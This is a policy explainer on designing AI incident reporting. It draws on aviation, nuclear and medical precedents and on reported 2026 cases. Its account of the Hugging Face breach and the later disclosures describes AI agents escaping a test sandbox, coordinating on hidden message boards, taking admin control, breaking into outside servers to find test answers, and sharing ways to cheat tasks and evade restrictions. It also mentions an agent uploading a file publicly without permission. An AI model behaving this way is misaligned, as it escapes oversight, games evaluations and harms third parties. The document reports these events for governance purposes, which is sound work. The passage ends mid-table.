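# Designing AI incident reporting and risk communication, with the record of aviation, medicine and product safety

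## What AI incident reporting is and how it was tested in July 2026

AI incident reporting means collecting accounts of events in which an AI system caused harm, or nearly did, and passing them to people who can act on them. Airlines, hospitals and makers of consumer goods have reported accidents to outside bodies for decades, but the practice is new for AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, still called "AI incident" an "emerging term".

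AI incident reporting faced a large test in July 2026, when AI agents got out of a test environment at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Agents are models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. These agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. The public heard of the break-in from Hugging Face, but did not learn until five days later that the agents were OpenAI's.

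### The basic terms

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A hazard is a condition that could lead to an incident, and people can report it before any event has occurred.

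If a test environment has a working internet connection but its operators believe it is sealed, the connection is a hazard. If an agent finds the connection and loads a harmless page, that is a near miss, and if the agent goes on to break into a stranger's database, that is an incident.

Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. The OECD and the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, limit the term to harm that has occurred, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes "near harm". Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Legislators have mostly used narrower terms for the events that companies must report. The EU Act uses "serious incident". California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use "critical safety incident" and place the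 duty to report on frontier developers, the companies that use the most computing power to train general-purpose models.

Mandatory reporting is required by law, with penalties for failing to report. Confidential reporting is voluntary, and the organisation that receives the report knows who the reporter is but protects their identity. Unlike with anonymous reporting, the organisation can call the reporter back to ask what happened next. Mandatory schemes suit serious events that a company would be unwise to hide, while confidential schemes are meant for slips and near misses that people would otherwise not report.

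Risk communication is the exchange of information about hazards. Unlike incident reporting, it does not have to start from an event. It runs in both directions. A developer can warn its customers about a weakness, or a hospital can tell a developer that nurses have begun to trust a tool too much.

### The reporting loop

A working system completes a loop of six steps: detect, report, triage, investigate, act, and send the lessons back.

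AI companies detect some incidents by running software that screens their models' inputs and outputs, and by periodically reviewing stored logs. These methods miss many others. In a study of generative-AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that people, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of the incidents.

Reporting passes an account of the event from the team where it happened to someone with a wider view. Triage then sorts reports by urgency and by who should act. It is the step most easily overwhelmed, because automated monitors raise many alerts that people still have to check. Investigators need the technical logs as well as organisational records of who approved a test, which safeguards staff had switched off and who heard about the first warning. Acting can mean repairing a system, withdrawing it or warning the people it affects.

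The last step is easy to neglect because skipping it causes no visible failure. Other companies may have the same hazard, but they can check for it only if somebody tells them. Sidhu and colleagues observe that collecting information about incidents does not by itself produce learning.

### Who sees what

No single party sees enough to run this loop alone. Developers hold the logs, including the written reasoning that many models produce as they work. Deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their own work or service, know what the tool was for, who relied on it and what normal operations look like. Users and bystanders experience the harm, often without knowing that an AI system contributed to it. Outside researchers find flaws by probing systems or looking for traces they leave. Cloud providers and testing contractors hold further information.

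Journalists uncover incidents that companies have not disclosed, usually because an employee talks. Earlier in 2026, an internal AI agent at Meta posted advice on a company forum without authorisation. An employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours employees without clearance could access sensitive company and user data. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* credits the news to The Information, a technology news outlet. Meta had rated the incident at its second-highest severity level and said nobody had misused the data.

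Aviation and medicine also divide knowledge among many parties, but in AI that knowledge is harder to combine, partly because one model serves many deployments. Airlines also fly many copies of one aircraft, but they all know its type and use it for the same purpose. A general-purpose model may run inside a tutoring app and a bank's help desk under different brand names, so one fault can produce complaints that look unrelated. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether such a fault counts as one incident or many.

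Harm from AI may also be spread thinly across many people. A patient who falls ill knows which pills they took, but a job applicant whom a screening program marks down slightly has nothing to notice. The damage shows only when someone combines the results of thousands of applicants. The developer's monitoring may miss such harm entirely, which leaves detection to the people affected.

AI incidents can also be harder for outsiders to see than plane crashes. When an agent misbehaves inside a company's test environment, the evidence is on that company's own machines, and outsiders often cannot see the event unless the developer tells them. In late July, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warned against reading anything into the silence of other developers, including Meta, which disclosed a break-in of its own within two weeks.

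### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards for these tests, which it ran in an environment meant to have no open connection to the internet. The fullest account of what followed is the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

The trouble began in May, when agents in training runs started leaving messages for one another in a shared software service. By 26 May, some of them had used a flaw in that service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and agents going online when they should not have been able to. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test and found the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

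On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the shared service offline. The next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI shut that installation down, tightened access, and told the software's maker about the flaw on 6 July. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

Detection worked three times before the breach, but the response that followed failed. The decision of 27 June was harder to fault at the time, because odd network activity is roughly what one expects from a hacking test. The July response is more instructive, because OpenAI investigated, acted and passed on a warning, yet treated the matter as a software fault. According to the OpenAI report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet grasp that the message board existed or what the agents' coordination meant. The repair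 left that behaviour in place. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the company's concession that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Between 10 and 13 July the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for the answers to their test. They ran code on 41 production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. Two models were involved: a research prototype, which carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

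Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut the intruders out and went public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system ran the intrusion from start to finish, with more than 17,000 recorded actions. The company did not know which model the agents used. It had told law enforcement, and it advised its users to replace their access tokens.

The same post also includes an example of an AI user communicating a risk to developers. Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and said it was reporting the problem to the companies concerned.

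At this point Hugging Face knew what had happened to its servers but could not identify the culprit. OpenAI held records that could have done so, but nobody there had connected them to the breach. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July OpenAI received another alert, this one about agents attacking its internal systems. While investigating on 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials as ones it had already replaced after the attack. It also reported that it had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Neither company had enough evidence to make the match alone, but they made it less than a day after they began comparing evidence.

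OpenAI (2026) told the public about the incident on 21 July and credited its own security team with discovering the anomalous activity. That is a fair description of the alert of 19 July, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face had published and about eight weeks after OpenAI staff had first seen agents on the internet.

The remaining details came out in stages. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July, and a day later OpenAI added that its models had used four accounts on four other services. At the end of July, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, still could not say exactly when OpenAI had realised that its models were responsible. The August report gave that date and appeared alongside an outside review of limited scope. California's reporting rules had not required any of these disclosures. According to Mission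 Local, a state official said that the breach "did not meet the threshold".

### The disclosures that followed

Three more disclosures of break-ins or takeovers followed within seven weeks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Meta made the second in a statement covered by Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). The third was about OpenAI again and came from outside the company, in Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). People found out in a different order in each case.

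| Event | When it happened | When the developer knew | When those affected knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems | 10–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from their own monitoring | 16 July (the breach); 21 July (whose agents) |
| Claude models in the systems of three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | Two heard from Anthropic, which sent notices on 27 July; Anthropic was still trying to reach the third on 30 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
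| A Meta model in one organisation's systems | Not public by 7 August | Not public by 7 August | Not public by 7 August | 5 August, from the press and Meta |
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | From May | Some weeks before 4 September, according to Reuters' sources | A moderator was deleting pages in June | 4 September, from outside researchers and Reuters |

OpenAI's statement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began two days after the statement and found three incidents within a day. In the worst, a model had accessed several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. Records of the earliest incident had existed since April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. This is the clearest evidence from the affair that sharing lessons from incidents works, but it is a single case, and it depended on voluntary decisions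 by both companies.

Public databases could not have filled the gap. The OECD's incident monitor draws on news reports. Its machine-written entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers events from April onwards that Anthropic did not make public until 30 July.

Anthropic also used its post to argue that its incidents were unlike OpenAI's. Its models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, a testing contractor, had left the connection open. Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. That may well be right, though one of the three models continued after recognising that its target was real. Outsiders could not check much of this account at the time. Anthropic promised one transcript, withheld the others to protect the organisations affected, and said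 it was discussing an independent review.

The Information first reported Meta's case, and Meta confirmed it (Osmonbekov, 2026). The contractor was again Irregular, and again a test machine had internet access that it should not have had. A body that received reports from both developers would have had a signal, meaning a pattern that suggests a shared hazard and calls for checking. A letter sent to Meta on 7 August by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) shows what outsiders still did not know. The office asked when Meta had detected the activity, when it had told the victim, whether it had notified any federal agency, and whether anything similar had happened before.

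The German case reached the public without the developer's help. Two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found more than 15,000 edits on a small wiki for programmers while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. Agents had turned the wiki into a message board for sharing ways to cheat on tasks and get round restrictions. The evidence linking the activity to OpenAI was circumstantial at first, consisting of user names, server logs and repeated visits to the site by OpenAI employees. Reuters also cited two people familiar with the matter, who said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet. OpenAI replied that it could not respond to a report it had not seen, that the activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face, and that it had disclosed relevant incidents.

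Three days later, a European Commission spokesperson confirmed that the Commission had an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). A company that has said nothing publicly may therefore still have reported an incident to a regulator.

On 16 September OpenAI published six further reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, all from training or testing, together with a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing such events. *OpenAI flags new incidents of 'concerning' behavior* (Chan, 2026) describes one in which an agent needed an online source to cite, so it uploaded a file to the public internet without asking the user. Several of the six look like near misses, a kind of event that AI companies had rarely made public. The framework is voluntary and run by OpenAI, so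 the company decides which events to include and when to disclose them.

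## Choosing the body that receives reports

The alternative to a company-run framework like OpenAI's is to send reports to an outside body, and the choice of body largely determines what can happen next. A regulator can order a company to change a system, but engineers may hesitate to confide in it. An industry association can easily understand technical logs but has little power over companies that don't report.

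In the summer of 2026, accounts of similar events went to law enforcement or to the European Commission, but Meta was not publicly known to have reported to any authority.

### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, break a reporting system into seven choices and use them to classify systems in nine US sectors: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The last column of the table shows the same seven choices for the portal that California opened for reports under SB 53.

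| Choice | Options | California's portal |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from events, or holding companies to account | Some of each |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, third parties, governments | Frontier developers and the public, to a state office |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety and security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss, harm | Mostly harm |
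| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for the public |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What follows a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Sharing with other agencies, and a yearly summary without names |

Whether a reporting system is meant for learning or accountability constrains most of its other design choices. Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both, because the two goals tend to call for opposite designs. People who expect a fine will not volunteer their mistakes, but a promise of leniency is of little use to someone who wants a company punished. Wei and Heim suggest that a government wanting both may have to build separate systems.

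The sectors also differ in how many reporting channels they use. When knowledge is scattered, a single channel misses much of it. US aviation collects reports of collisions between aircraft and wildlife through one main system and at least ten others, and by one estimate 91% of collisions reach the authorities. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added detail to another 7% that had also come from other sources. Pesticide reporting involves farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and several layers of government, because the harm can appear far from the field. AI looks more like pesticides than aircraft in this respect.

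Additional reporting channels help only if someone combines the reports. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies run at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another, and the resulting reports are hard to combine. AI incidents are even harder to sort, because most sectors treat safety (protecting people from the system) and security (protecting the system from people) as separate subjects with separate authorities. The July breach was a safety failure at OpenAI and a security incident at Hugging Face, so under that division the two companies' reports could easily have gone to different authorities.

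Wei and Heim offer these findings for designers to consider. They did not measure which arrangement prevents the most harm, and they studied only the United States.

### Five kinds of receiving body

Five types of organisation could plausibly receive AI incident reports. The ratings below are judgements based on the record of other sectors, and a well-staffed organisation of any type may do better than its rating.

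| Receiving body | Independence | Expertise | Power to act | Appeal to reporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Separate from companies, but has its own reputation to protect | Good on the law and the sector, often thin on AI | Strong | Weak for voluntary reports |
| Emergency-management office | High | Good at coordination, thin on AI | Can mobilise others, rarely penalises | Simple to contact |
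| Public body without enforcement powers | High | Depends on its staff | Recommendations only | Strong, if reporters see results |
| Industry-run body | Low | Strong | Peer pressure, unless insurers or a regulator add to it | Strong for members, weak for outsiders |
| Federation of sector regulators | As for each regulator | Strong on each use of AI, weaker on the models underneath | Strong within each sector | Good if there is one point of entry |

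Regulators run most of the mandatory schemes that Wei and Heim examined, because a duty to report has little effect if nobody can punish those who ignore it. Some evidence suggests that such duties change how companies behave. Wei and Heim cite Kesari (2023), who found that consumers made about 10% fewer identity theft complaints, on average, where companies had to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general. But companies that report to a regulator fear fines, and the regulator may prefer not to hear about incidents that make its own supervision look poor.

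An emergency-management office has no such stake, and it is used to working out who should deal with a problem. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and forwards each to the agency concerned. A caller does not have to know whether the railway regulator or the environmental one handles a derailed chemical wagon. But forwarding a report takes much less expertise than understanding it, and staff who mostly plan for fires and floods would need help to read an AI agent's logs.

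The usual argument for a public body without enforcement powers comes from aviation. NASA runs the confidential reporting system on the regulator's behalf, and pilots trust it partly because NASA cannot punish them. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, also lacks regulatory authority, and companies join its investigations partly to learn what it finds. But independence does not guarantee reports. NASA runs a similar system for American railways, and only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, some of which later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective.

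Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose a federated system in which a single government authority would set the minimum contents of a report, and sector agencies or non-governmental bodies would adapt them to their own fields. The system is "hybrid" because it would combine mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from organisations and individuals not required to report, and reports from the public. A separate board would investigate the most serious events. Their main evidence is American healthcare, where reliance on voluntary reporting and a patchwork of state schemes left incidents unreported and the data impossible to compare.

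A federation suits AI that does one job in one industry. A medical regulator can judge better than any AI office whether a diagnostic tool put patients in danger. A federation suits general-purpose models less well, since one fault may reach the medical regulator as a misread scan and the banking regulator as a refused loan. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre, Appel et al., 2025) describes a similar problem among researchers, who often tell one developer about a flaw that affects several. It proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center to route each report to every company concerned. The centre would handle flaws found by researchers, but a federation could use the same kind of hub for incidents.

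On this record, a new system should probably combine two bodies. Serious incidents should go to a regulator that can compel an answer, and voluntary reports should go to a public body that cannot punish anyone. A single intake office can take both kinds, provided it tells reporters before they begin which body will see their report. An industry body can add expertise, and the nuclear power industry has tested how much such a body can do.

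### The nuclear industry's own watchdog

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling water, but they worked out the problem in time to prevent serious damage to the reactor. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, faced much the same sequence but didn't work it out in time, and part of the core melted. The manufacturer and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had both known about the Ohio event, but neither had given other plants a clear warning.

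The companies that ran America's nuclear reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979. Its staff collect reports of events from the plants and circulate those with lessons for others. Its inspection teams, which include engineers on loan from rival plants, visit and grade each site about every two years.

The institute cannot fine anybody or close a reactor. It relies first on embarrassment, since the chief executives of all the operators meet in private and hear how each plant scored. Operators also face financial pressure, because the industry's mutual insurer requires policyholders to belong to the institute and considers the grades when setting premiums. Both pressures rest on the companies' belief that another accident at any plant could end the whole industry, a shared risk reflected in the title of Joseph Rees's 1994 study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*.

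American reactors became much more reliable. They produced a little over half of their possible output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, and they had far fewer emergency shutdowns. It is hard to say how much of this the institute achieved, because the federal regulator tightened its own rules over the same period and owners had strong financial reasons to keep plants running.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows more clearly how peer pressure worked. The institute criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left in 1988. Peer pressure contributed to their departure, but only after the regulator had closed the plant.

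The institute keeps its event reports and grades from the public. After it shared some event reports with the regulator, a campaign group sued the regulator for copies. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could withhold them, because the institute had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release such material. Secrecy probably makes plant managers more candid, but people living near a reactor cannot see its grade, and outsiders cannot easily check whether the grades are right. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. Both the institute, on its visits, and the regulator, in its inspections, had missed it.

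The AI industry lacks most of what made the institute effective. Nuclear operators ran similar reactors, and for much of this period they were regional monopolies that lost little by helping one another. AI developers compete for the same customers, and Wei and Heim expect that rivalry to discourage voluntary reporting. They also have no mutual insurer that can make membership a condition of cover. Fear of a shared disaster may be growing after July, but no AI accident has yet threatened to shut down the industry.

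### The public bodies now taking AI reports

California chose its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters, to receive reports through a portal at its cybersecurity centre. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, named after the formal title of SB 53, developers and members of the public can use the portal to report critical safety incidents in confidence. Large frontier developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries could give the office some idea of what is happening inside the companies before anything goes wrong.

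The office cannot penalise a company that fails to report. The law leaves that to the state's attorney general. This separates the people who take reports from the people who sue, but only loosely, because the office may pass reports on. A developer's lawyers will assume that anything sent to the portal could reach the attorney general.

New York chose a regulator to receive reports. From 1 January 2027, the RAISE Act sends them to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department has required financial companies to report cyber incidents since 2017, so it has experience running a reporting system. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes an office with wider powers than California's. It can write regulations, including new reporting requirements about what companies do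 after an incident, and share reports with other agencies. From 2028 it must also publish an anonymised yearly account of incidents, with any changes to the law that it recommends.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority broad. However, the attorney general is the one who can seek the larger penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office itself can fine a company $1,000 a day, but only over the statement of identity and ownership that large developers must file.

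New York also requires each large frontier developer, defined as one with annual revenue above $500 million, to pay a share of the department's costs, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The levy makes the office less dependent on the general state budget, but because so few companies are large enough to pay, each will have a strong interest in how big the office becomes. Neither state's law sets a minimum number of staff, and the value of both offices will depend heavily on whether they can hire people who understand the models.

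The EU divides incident reporting between two levels. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, which can also fine them. Once the relevant part of the AI Act applies, providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will report to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product safety rules. Where a product or industry already has a regulator, the Act mostly leaves AI to that regulator, so the result resembles the federation Dixon and Frase proposed. Ireland named fifteen existing bodies to share the work, while Spain set up a dedicated agency.

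National authorities must pass reports of serious incidents on to the Commission. In principle, this lets the AI Office connect a misread scan in one country with a refused loan in another, but it may lack the capacity to do so. In 2025 the Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125 people, who also write guidance, supervise developers and promote European AI. The Act requires national authorities to have permanent staff with a deep understanding of the technology but doesn't specify how many, so countries may differ widely in what they can do with a report.

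### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026 technology companies proposed their own body to receive reports, the Shared AI Findings Exchange. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, introduced the draft in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The exchange would collect reports of AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, look for safeguards that keep failing and publish advice. Staff at Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft as members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition Nvidia had launched in July.

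The proposed duties are fairly demanding. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report any case in which an AI system entered someone else's systems without permission or exposed confidential information, along with certain near misses. They would send the Exchange a confidential first report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and report on repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive adds that members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data.

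The draft also rules out misunderstanding as a defence, which Anthropic offered in July. A member that believed an environment was simulated would still have to report, because "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". The Hugging Face breach, which fell below California's threshold, would plainly have been reportable under the draft, as would the break-ins by Claude and Meta's model.

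Speed is a large part of the case for the Exchange. The alliance produced its draft about a week after it formed, whereas New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year and a half after the legislature passed it in June 2025. The companies involved also have the right expertise, because they run the servers and security tools that agents attack, and Hugging Face has itself been attacked. Confidentiality should make it easier to share details that would embarrass a company or help an attacker, and membership can cross state and national borders. If the analysis works, members would get tests and detection rules they could use immediately, which a yearly summary to a legislature can't provide.

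The main criticism concerns who would be in charge. The Linux Foundation promises that no single vendor or part of the industry will control the findings, but governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official who once reported his own mistake to NASA, argues that the draft copies aviation's system without its most important part. He notes that pilots send their reports to a public body with no commercial interest in them, and that the draft has no equivalent. The Exchange would in effect decide what counts as an AI incident and which lessons the public hears, and Accascina regards these as governance functions whatever the industry calls them.

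Accascina would leave companies to keep building, without governments taking over, but would give public-interest institutions a say in the categories and test designs from the start. Lessons would be public by default, while reports would stay confidential. The precedent is ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses, which grew out of a 1998 US government plan and did not fully leave American oversight until 2016. That history is a reasonable warning about adding legitimacy late, but it also shows that a privately led body can do useful work for years before the question of its legitimacy is settled.

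Justin Philip Flores, a reader of the article, objected that an exchange that depends on volunteered evidence has little leverage over companies whose failures outsiders cannot see. Accascina replied that the Exchange would at least provide a common record where none exists. Members would also take some legal risk by reporting, since the draft contains no safe harbour, meaning a promise that regulators or courts will not use a report against the company that made it. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. That may be true of security teams, which already share information about attacks, but their employers' lawyers may be less willing to share a report about the company's own agent.

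The gap in membership is more serious than any of this. The Stack's *nvidia moves open security alliance to linux foundation* lists Microsoft and Mistral as members of the alliance but says OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined when Nvidia handed it over on 2 September. Had the Exchange existed in July with the same members, it would have heard from Hugging Face, the victim, but could not have required a report from the company whose agents were responsible. The nuclear institute avoided this problem because every operator belonged and the insurer made leaving expensive. A government could create similar pressure by requiring companies that sell it AI to join, or by offering some legal protection for reports to an exchange that meets public standards.

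In September the alliance's site, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed the Exchange as a request for comments, and there has been no public sign since that it has begun taking reports.

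## Deciding which events must be reported, and how fast

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California already had an office to receive incident reports and a law requiring developers to send them. State officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in, because it fell below the law's reporting threshold, the test for whether a company must report an event. The threshold and the reporting deadline determine which events the receiving body hears about and whether it hears in time to act.

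### Three decisions inside a threshold

Legislators have to decide whether an event must hurt someone before it has to be reported. Harm that has already happened is easier to recognise and harder for a company to dispute, but a rule based on it gives no warning before the first victim. Rules in other sectors also cover events that could have caused harm. American manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries, and also any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. Under international aviation rules, an event is a "serious incident" if an accident was highly probable, so a near-collision between two airliners can qualify even if both land safely.

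A minimum level of severity keeps trivial events out. China's 2025 cybersecurity rules set it partly in numbers, requiring reports of leaks of more than a million people's personal data and of direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Numerical thresholds are clear, but in the first days a company may not know how many records an intruder copied. Words such as "serious" can be applied without an exact count, but the company makes the first judgement about what they mean.

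The remaining decision is whether companies must report events during internal testing. Car makers run crash tests on closed tracks, and nobody expects them to report those crashes. Drug trials involve real patients, so in the United States a company running one must tell the regulator about an unexpected serious reaction to the drug within 15 days, or within 7 if it is fatal or life-threatening. AI tests looked like crash tests until July 2026, when the agents reached other people's servers. Drug trials are now a better comparison for tests of agents that can get onto a network.

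### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
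- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft.

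If an incident causes no injury or damage, developers therefore have to report it only if it involves deception. The statute does not define "loss of control", so developers must decide what the phrase covers.

The duty is broad in other respects. It applies to every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, regardless of revenue. The definitions do not require the model to be on sale, and the report must state whether the incident involved internal use.

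Legislators added the injury conditions late in the bill's passage. In the summer of 2025, a California State Senate press release said developers would have to report "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control". An analysis written for the California Legislature later listed an amendment that limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a guide to the final text, traces the words "death or bodily injury" to the last round of amendments.

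Alexandra Tsalidis, a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risk, objected to the result at the time. She told the San Francisco Public Press that stolen weights should be "a huge, huge red flag" in themselves, because the theft makes later injuries possible.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a broader test in June 2025. Under that version of the RAISE Act, a developer would have had to report an event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" if it was one of the listed types. These included stolen or escaped weights, a critical failure of technical controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had used nearly the same language.

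The final RAISE Act drops this test and adopts California's definition, which covers a small set of events. From January 2027, developers must report these events to New York within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for California.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing California's SB 53, says the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York changed the deadline, so companies have reason to check each state's version separately.

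No federal law sets a common test. If federal reporting rules are adopted that are at least as strict as California's, the state code lets the Office of Emergency Services designate them as a substitute, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research site. A developer could then satisfy California by following the federal rules. In November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan released an updated FRONTIER Act. It would set a federal minimum for AI legislation, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

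### The EU's two duties and the OECD's definition

A "serious incident" under the EU AI Act is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

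Europe's test requires actual harm, as most of California's does, but one death is enough, and so is a breach of rights without physical injury. A hiring program that unlawfully discriminates could therefore qualify in Europe, though no American frontier law would cover it. The test also includes harm caused "indirectly", so if a program misreads a scan and a doctor then gives the wrong treatment, the doctor's involvement does not remove the provider's duty to report.

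Article 73 of the Act places the reporting duty on providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software. It was due to take effect in August 2026. In May, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Until those rules take effect, Article 73 will cover almost no systems.

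Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps developers show they comply, sets fixed deadlines for these reports. Unlike the Act's definition, the Code also names serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-copying of weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must report under the Act but is not bound by the Code's deadlines.

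The European rules are weakest on testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, so a developer whose unreleased model attacks somebody can argue that the Act does not apply. The Code, however, calls for risk management throughout a model's life, including before release. OpenAI did send the Commission a report about its agents' takeover of the German wiki. This suggests that the company thought the duty applied, or thought it wiser to act as though it did.

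The OECD's definition creates no reporting duty, but legislators borrow from it. Its threshold is the lowest of the four, because any injury, disruption, violation of rights or damage makes an event an incident. More severe cases are called "serious AI incidents", and events that could plausibly lead to harm are called hazards. A regulator could set a different reporting duty for each level, such as an urgent report for a serious incident and a periodic summary for hazards.

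### When the clock starts

A reporting deadline needs a defined starting event. If it ran from the incident, outsiders could easily check whether a company was late, but many companies would miss the deadline before they knew of the incident. Anthropic's earliest break-in dated from April, and the company found it no earlier than 23 July. The rules below therefore all use a later starting point.

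| Rule | Event | First report due | Clock starts at | Later reports | In force in December 2026 |
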